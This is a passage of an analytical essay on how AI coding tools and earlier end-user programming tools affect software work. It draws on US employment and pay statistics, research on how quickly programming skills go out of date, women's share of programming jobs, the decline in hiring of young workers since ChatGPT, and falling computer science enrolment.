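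How well users can check a program depends largely on what they can see. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) notes that an application with buttons and screens is hard to write but easy to try out. Such an application resembles the temperature formula in this respect. If the school-trips application puts a pupil on the wrong bus, a teacher will notice. But a teacher who logs in and sees the right list of pupils can't tell from that whether a stranger could see it too. Checking this requires requesting the list without logging in, which a person who has never heard of access control has no reason to try. The study's main finding is that computer science achievement and writing skills predict proficiency at vibe coding, which suggests that some knowledge of computing helps even where results are visible.

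Burnett and Scaffidi describe a system from 2005 that turned descriptions in ordinary English into Python. It could handle only a limited range of requests, users found it hard to predict what program they would get, and they needed to know Python to check the result. AI has largely removed the first limitation, but the other two remain for anyone who can't read the code.

Deng and colleagues found that asking for an application fit for real use, and adding security checks to the agent's setup, reduced vulnerabilities more than anything else they tried, though neither eliminated them. A company like Lovable can build in such checks for all its users at once, much as the specialists behind Java's garbage collector automated memory management for Java programmers. That would reduce the skill needed to make safe software, not just software that runs. But built-in checks can't supply facts that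 only the user has, such as which teachers may see a pupil's medical notes.

### Did these tools take work from professionals?

A tool that lets non-programmers write software replaces a programmer only if its users would otherwise have hired one rather than gone without the software.

For spreadsheets, the second answer seems right in most cases. Panko reports that researchers found 9,120 spreadsheets with formulas in the files of the energy company Enron, containing over 20 million formula cells. No company would have paid programmers to write all of those, and the information systems departments of the time already had more requests than they could handle. Spreadsheets took over sums that clerks had done by hand, so clerks probably had the most to fear from them. Spreadsheets also created some new work for specialists, including the auditors who inspected the 85 spreadsheets.

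AI seems both to make new software possible and to replace work that developers would have been paid to do. Fawzy and colleagues asked whether it let people build software they could not have built otherwise. The typical non-developer strongly agreed, while the typical professional was neutral. A school that wanted an application for its trips, for example, probably had no budget for a developer. But that question didn't cover whether people would have paid somebody else to build the software, and some company founders certainly would have. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, said in March 2025 that a quarter of its latest companies had code written almost entirely by AI. Michels and colleagues describe the founders of these companies as people whose alternative was to hire a developer. Developers have lost some of that work, at least until the companies grow, although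 a few of the companies might never have started if they had needed to pay for it.

Flawed software could also create work for professionals who repair it, but nobody has measured how often its owners pay for repairs. In March 2025 a founder without technical training announced that he had built a paid online service, Enrichlead, with no handwritten code. Within two days people were bypassing its payment page and using access keys he had left exposed. He closed the service soon afterwards.

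## Jobs, pay and entry into programming, 1960 to 2026

Official statistics cover people whose main job is programming, but not the accountants and company founders who write software on the side. They can show whether more people entered the occupation as the tools improved, and whether pay fell as they entered. The US statistics go back about half a century, though the government has changed its job categories several times.

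### How programmers became developers

The US census first listed programmers as a separate occupation in 1970, so only estimates exist for 1960. The census counted about 250,000 computer specialists in 1970, most of them programmers, and about 500,000 in 1980. By 2000 the Bureau of Labor Statistics was also counting "software engineers", whom it later renamed "software developers". According to the Bureau, developers design software and programmers write the code that carries out the designs. This division resembles Braverman's separation of planning from execution, but many people do both, and their employer's choice of title decides which group they belong to.

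The Bureau's survey of employers gives these rounded figures:

| Occupation | Jobs, 2000 | Jobs, 2023 | Median pay, 2000 | Median pay, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 530,000 | 120,000 | $102,000 | $100,000 |
| Software engineers or developers | 640,000 | 1,660,000 | $121,000 | $132,000 |
| Both | 1,170,000 | 1,780,000 | $112,000 | $130,000 |

Pay is in 2023 dollars, and the last row gives the average of the two medians, weighted by number of jobs. The total number of jobs in the first two rows rose by 52%, about three times as fast as US employment as a whole. Either row alone would be misleading, because jobs in the first fell by more than three-quarters while those in the second grew rapidly.

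The split also affects pay. Programmers' pay fell by about 2% and developers' rose by 9%, but pay for the two groups together rose by 16% because developers, who are better paid, grew from just over half of the total to more than nine-tenths. Average pay for all US workers rose by about an eighth over the same years, so people who write software roughly kept pace with everyone else.

In Autor and Thompson's model, a tool that removed only the hardest tasks would have let more people in and lowered their relative pay, while one that removed only easy tasks would have raised pay without adding jobs. Neither explains how the occupation grew by half while its relative pay held up. Demand for software must have grown, or the job must have gained new tasks, and probably both. Phone applications, for example, created work that didn't exist in 1980. Better tools may have caused some of this growth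 by making software cheaper, as Bessen's argument suggests, but the totals don't show how much.

It is harder to explain why programmers, the shrinking group, lost both jobs and relative pay. The pattern suggests that the occupation lost tasks, but Autor and Thompson found that wages didn't usually fall in occupations that lost tasks. Employers may instead have given their best-paid programmers the title of developer, which would lower the number and average pay of the remaining programmers even if nobody's work changed.

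Short-term changes in employment also depend heavily on whether the figures cover programmers or software developers. Yu and Moon cite a 27.5% fall in US programmer employment between 2023 and 2025 as background to their interviews. In the same government data, the number of software developers hardly changed. For developers, even the direction of change can differ between sources. ADP Research, part of a payroll company, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, whereas the Bureau's survey shows clear growth over roughly those years. ADP's data come mainly from its own clients, so the Bureau's figure is probably the better guide to the national total.

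Formal requirements have risen since the 1960s, when private programming schools accepted anyone with a high school diploma who could pay. The Bureau now lists a bachelor's degree as the usual education for entering either occupation. But degrees also became much more common across the whole workforce, and an employer with many graduates to choose from can ask for a degree the work doesn't need.

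### How quickly technical skills lose value

An occupation can grow while some of its members lose out. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared the skills listed in online job advertisements in 2007 and 2019. They called a skill new if it appeared in at least 1,000 advertisements in 2019 and either had not existed in 2007 or had become at least 20 times as common since. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs required at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% in fields such as education and law. About 16% of the computer and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

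One measure of the overall rate of change in an occupation is the sum of the differences between years in the share of advertisements that mention each skill, with rises and falls both counted as positive. Suppose an occupation has only three skills. Flash drops from 30% of advertisements to none, Python rises from 10% to 50%, and SQL stays at 40%. The score is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7. Real scores are higher because a typical advertisement lists about nine skills. Computer occupations scored highest, at 4.8. The average was 3.0, and schoolteachers scored 1.6.

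Their model of what this does to pay has two parts. People learn on the job, but some of what they know goes out of date each year. In year *t* of a career, a worker earns

*w* × (*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*) × (1 − Δ)^(*t* − 1),

where *w* is the rate of pay in that career, *H* is what the worker learned in school, *a* is what they learn each year, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Take two careers that are alike except that one starts with 45% higher pay and replaces 3% of its tasks a year instead of 2%. After ten years, the advantage is 1.45 × (0.97/0.98)^10 − 1, or about 31%. A difference of one percentage point a year has removed almost a third of it.

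The actual figures follow a similar path, though more slowly. Between 2009 and 2017, Americans with degrees in computer science or engineering earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by the age of 50. People who worked in computing or engineering without a degree in either subject started with an advantage of nearly 40%, which halved within a decade. In most occupations, employers were less likely to ask for new skills when advertising for experienced people than for beginners. In computing and engineering, about 41% of advertisements asked for new skills, both for beginners and for people with 12 years' experience.

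Change therefore seems to have hurt mostly experienced people, whose pay still rose with age but more slowly than other graduates' pay. Deming and Noray compared people of different ages in the same years, so the 50-year-olds had studied in the 1980s and may have differed from younger graduates in other ways. Many people also avoided the slower pay growth by leaving. Computer science and engineering graduates who worked outside those fields saw their pay advantage grow with age, and the most able graduates of these subjects tended to leave technical work earliest. Deming and Noray attribute this to fast learners gaining more in a career where what they learn stays useful.

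The decline of Flash is a rare chance to see what happens to programmers when demand for a single skill collapses. Flash was widely used for web animation and games until Apple announced that it would no longer support it. According to Deming and Noray's summary of a study by Horton and Tambe, demand for Flash skills "died quickly", but Flash programmers' wages did not suffer because they soon learned other technical skills.

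Flash programmers could switch tools easily because Flash's programming language was closely related to JavaScript and they already knew how to plan a program and find its faults. Demand for web programmers was also growing. The case supports the idea that programmers can change tools when one becomes obsolete, as they have done since Fortran. It is weaker evidence about a change that also affects planning and fault-finding, because those skills made the switch easy.

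### Women's changing share

Women's share of programming jobs rose and then fell, which suggests that tools that lowered the skill needed to program were not enough to open the occupation to everyone. Women held a little under a quarter of US programming jobs in 1970 and about a third by 1990. They now hold about a quarter of computing jobs. Their share of bachelor's degrees in computing peaked at 37% in the mid-1980s and had dropped to about 18% by 2010.

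Historians disagree about when and why men came to dominate programming. Ensmenger argues that programming began as work for women and that employers made it masculine during the 1950s and 1960s. They selected recruits using aptitude tests that favoured mathematical training, which more men had, and personality profiles that favoured people who disliked dealing with others. Later, professional bodies and degree requirements helped keep women out.

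The historian Thomas Misa objects that this puts the change too early. Women's share grew from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, when it would be expected to fall if employers had already driven them out. The census figures support his timing. But a biased test can slow a rise without reversing it, so Ensmenger could still be right that employers' methods kept the share lower than it would otherwise have been.

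Other explanations concern the 1980s. Margolis and Fisher, who interviewed computing students at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, found that boys had often grown up with a home computer that the family treated as theirs, so they arrived with experience that most of the girls lacked. University departments were also short of teachers and began to restrict entry, often by demanding high marks in early courses. This favoured students who could already program, so it would have added to the advantage of boys with home computers. BASIC, which made it easier for children to program, may therefore have widened the gap between those who had a computer and those who didn't.

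Garbage-collected languages such as Java spread while women's share was falling, so making programming easier was not enough by itself to raise that share. None of this shows that better languages drove women away.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best evidence on entry into work since AI tools arrived comes from ADP's payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly help with. The most exposed group includes software developers and programmers, but also accountants, receptionists and customer service staff.

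Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if their number had grown as fast as in the other jobs (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). The same calculation on data to July 2025 gave 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and overall employment in the sample grew.

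Employers cut back on young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more. Young people in those occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. The change is easy to miss because employers don't usually announce that they are hiring less.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to separate requests to carry out a task from requests for help, such as an explanation or a check of the user's own work. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly carried out tasks, but not where it mostly helped. Employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in the first kind of use, and the difference shrank with age. This is the paper's most direct evidence that AI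 is involved in the declines, though the occupations may also differ in other ways.

Base pay hardly changed with exposure to AI. The researchers suggest that AI may have removed expert and inexpert tasks in roughly equal measure, so that the effects Autor and Thompson predicted cancelled out, or that employers are slow to change pay. The payroll data also leave out bonuses and company shares, which are a large part of many developers' earnings. For a time, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers. Employers may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average even if no individual's pay rose.

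The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Job advertisements have fallen too. Yu and Moon cite a 25% fall in entry-level postings at the 15 largest US technology firms between 2023 and 2024. In South Korea, postings in information technology fell by 43% over the same period, and only 4.4% were for beginners. Advertisements are a less reliable measure than payrolls, partly because AI makes them easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers now post more jobs but have less intention of filling them.

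### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

Technology companies faced several other changes at about the same time. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive to pay developers now for a product that would earn money later. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have needed fewer people afterwards. And from 2022, a change to Section 174 of the tax code stopped them from deducting the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it.

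The tax change could hurt a small company badly. A company that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers in the United States had no profit to tax under the old rule. The new rule made it spread the deduction over five years, with only a tenth allowed in the first, so it owed tax on $900,000 it had already spent. At the 21% corporate rate, that comes to $189,000.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. If another cause explained the gap between the two groups, controlling for that cause should shrink the gap.

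| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| How much of the work people do from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

They tested the technology-specific explanations on a slightly different sample, in which the gap was 19.3 points. It fell to 19.0 when they left out all computer occupations and to 16.6 when they left out technology firms.

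Interest rates look like a poor explanation for the gap as a whole. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction work, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how much software companies depended on low interest rates.

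Over-hiring explains part of the pattern. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. They had lost the earlier gain by November 2022. If companies had only been correcting for over-hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. Other researchers have also found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT came out, which AI can't explain.

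Leaving out computer occupations shows that the problem evidently extends beyond technology, but it reveals little about what happened to programmers, because it removes them from the data. Suppose AI reduced the hiring of young accountants and receptionists, while taxes and over-hiring reduced the hiring of young programmers. The gap would look much the same with or without the programmers, as it would if AI had caused all of it, so the table can't distinguish between the two explanations. People who cite the study as proof that AI took junior programmers' jobs usually overlook this.

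In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, which allows a better test of the tax explanation for programmers. If the earlier tax rule had been the main obstacle to hiring young developers, that hiring should have started to recover within about a year. The gap across all exposed jobs widened from 15% to 19% over that year. This is weak evidence against the tax explanation, but a separate figure for young developers would be much more informative.

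Education is the most serious alternative explanation, because adjusting for it cuts the gap in half, from about 18 points to 9. Students who spent part of college in the pandemic may have learned less, and graduates hold most of the exposed jobs. But AI may also do best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The researchers treat the two figures as a range. The same pattern also appears in occupations where few workers have degrees, so disrupted schooling can't explain the whole gap.

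Researchers disagree about how far working from home explains the link between AI and the loss of junior jobs. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it accounted for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found the link. Companies whose staff work from home may find beginners harder to train, so remote work and AI could also reinforce each other's effects.

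The size of the gap is also somewhat uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, and the survey figure could easily be zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, the sector that includes most software companies, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration. So the 19% figure is a poor guide to young Americans in general, but the fall in exposed office jobs is probably real. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in a summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates which allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they are calculated.

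Young women have fared worse than young men, because women hold more of the exposed jobs at every age. Few of the exposed jobs women hold are in programming. Men in the most exposed occupations are more concentrated in technical work such as software development.

### Fewer students

Students seem to be responding to the job market. In autumn 2026 enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges. The Center will publish final figures in January.

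Individual universities show how sudden the turn was. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes years of rapid growth followed by a sharp decline at large and small institutions alike. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of undergraduates in computer science rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 a year later. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors in the subject but only 34 juniors, MarketWatch reports. The effect has reached graduation at Stanford, where the number of bachelor's degrees in computer science dropped by 70, or almost 14%, in 2026, according to Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*

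The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) attributes pressure on enrolment to costs, new limits on federal loans for graduate students, and uncertainty about technology jobs because of AI. The loan limits can't explain why undergraduates are avoiding computing, and high costs should affect other subjects too. Expectations about jobs are the most likely reason, although some students may have moved to data science, which US statistics can classify separately.

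Those expectations may be wrong, and students have turned away from the subject before. US bachelor's degrees in computing fell from about 42,000 in 1986 to about 25,000 in the mid-1990s, and again from about 60,000 in 2004 to about 38,000 in 2009, after the internet boom collapsed. Both times the number later passed its old peak. Students choose a subject several years before they look for a job, so a bad year for hiring can lead to a shortage of graduates by the time hiring recovers. The present fall is at least partly due to this cycle. But if AI agents keep taking over more of the work, there may be no shortage this time.

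Coding schools, which teach programming in a few months, were affected sooner. At Codesmith, 83% of part-time students who finished in the second half of 2021 found full-time technical jobs within six months, compared with 37% of those who finished in 2023. AI tools were still weak in 2023, so a general slump in hiring probably caused most of the drop. These schools were one of the main ways into programming for people without a computing degree, and employers pass over such people first when experienced applicants are plentiful.

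### Averages and individual skill

Averages in an occupation can change without any change in the people, which is a problem when employment figures are used, as they sometimes are, to argue that programmers have become more or less skilled. Suppose a company has six programmers with ten years' experience and four with one year, an average of 6.4 years. If it lets the four go, the average rises to 10 years, although no one has learned anything. The company's average pay will rise too. Someone who saw only the payroll might wrongly conclude that AI had made programming a more expert job.

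The four who left may find work elsewhere, retrain as nurses or give up looking. Payroll records omit them once they leave the firms in the data, and never include people no firm hired. These are mostly the people who miss out on learning, so the loss is hardest to see in the statistics that would suggest it is happening.

Job and pay figures also don't measure skill loss among developers who stay in the field. A developer who can no longer find a fault without an agent and one who has used an agent to master a new language each count as one job, perhaps at the same salary. Pay reflects what an employer expects from a person who has the usual tools, so it would reflect the difference between these two developers only if the employer had a reason to take the agent away.
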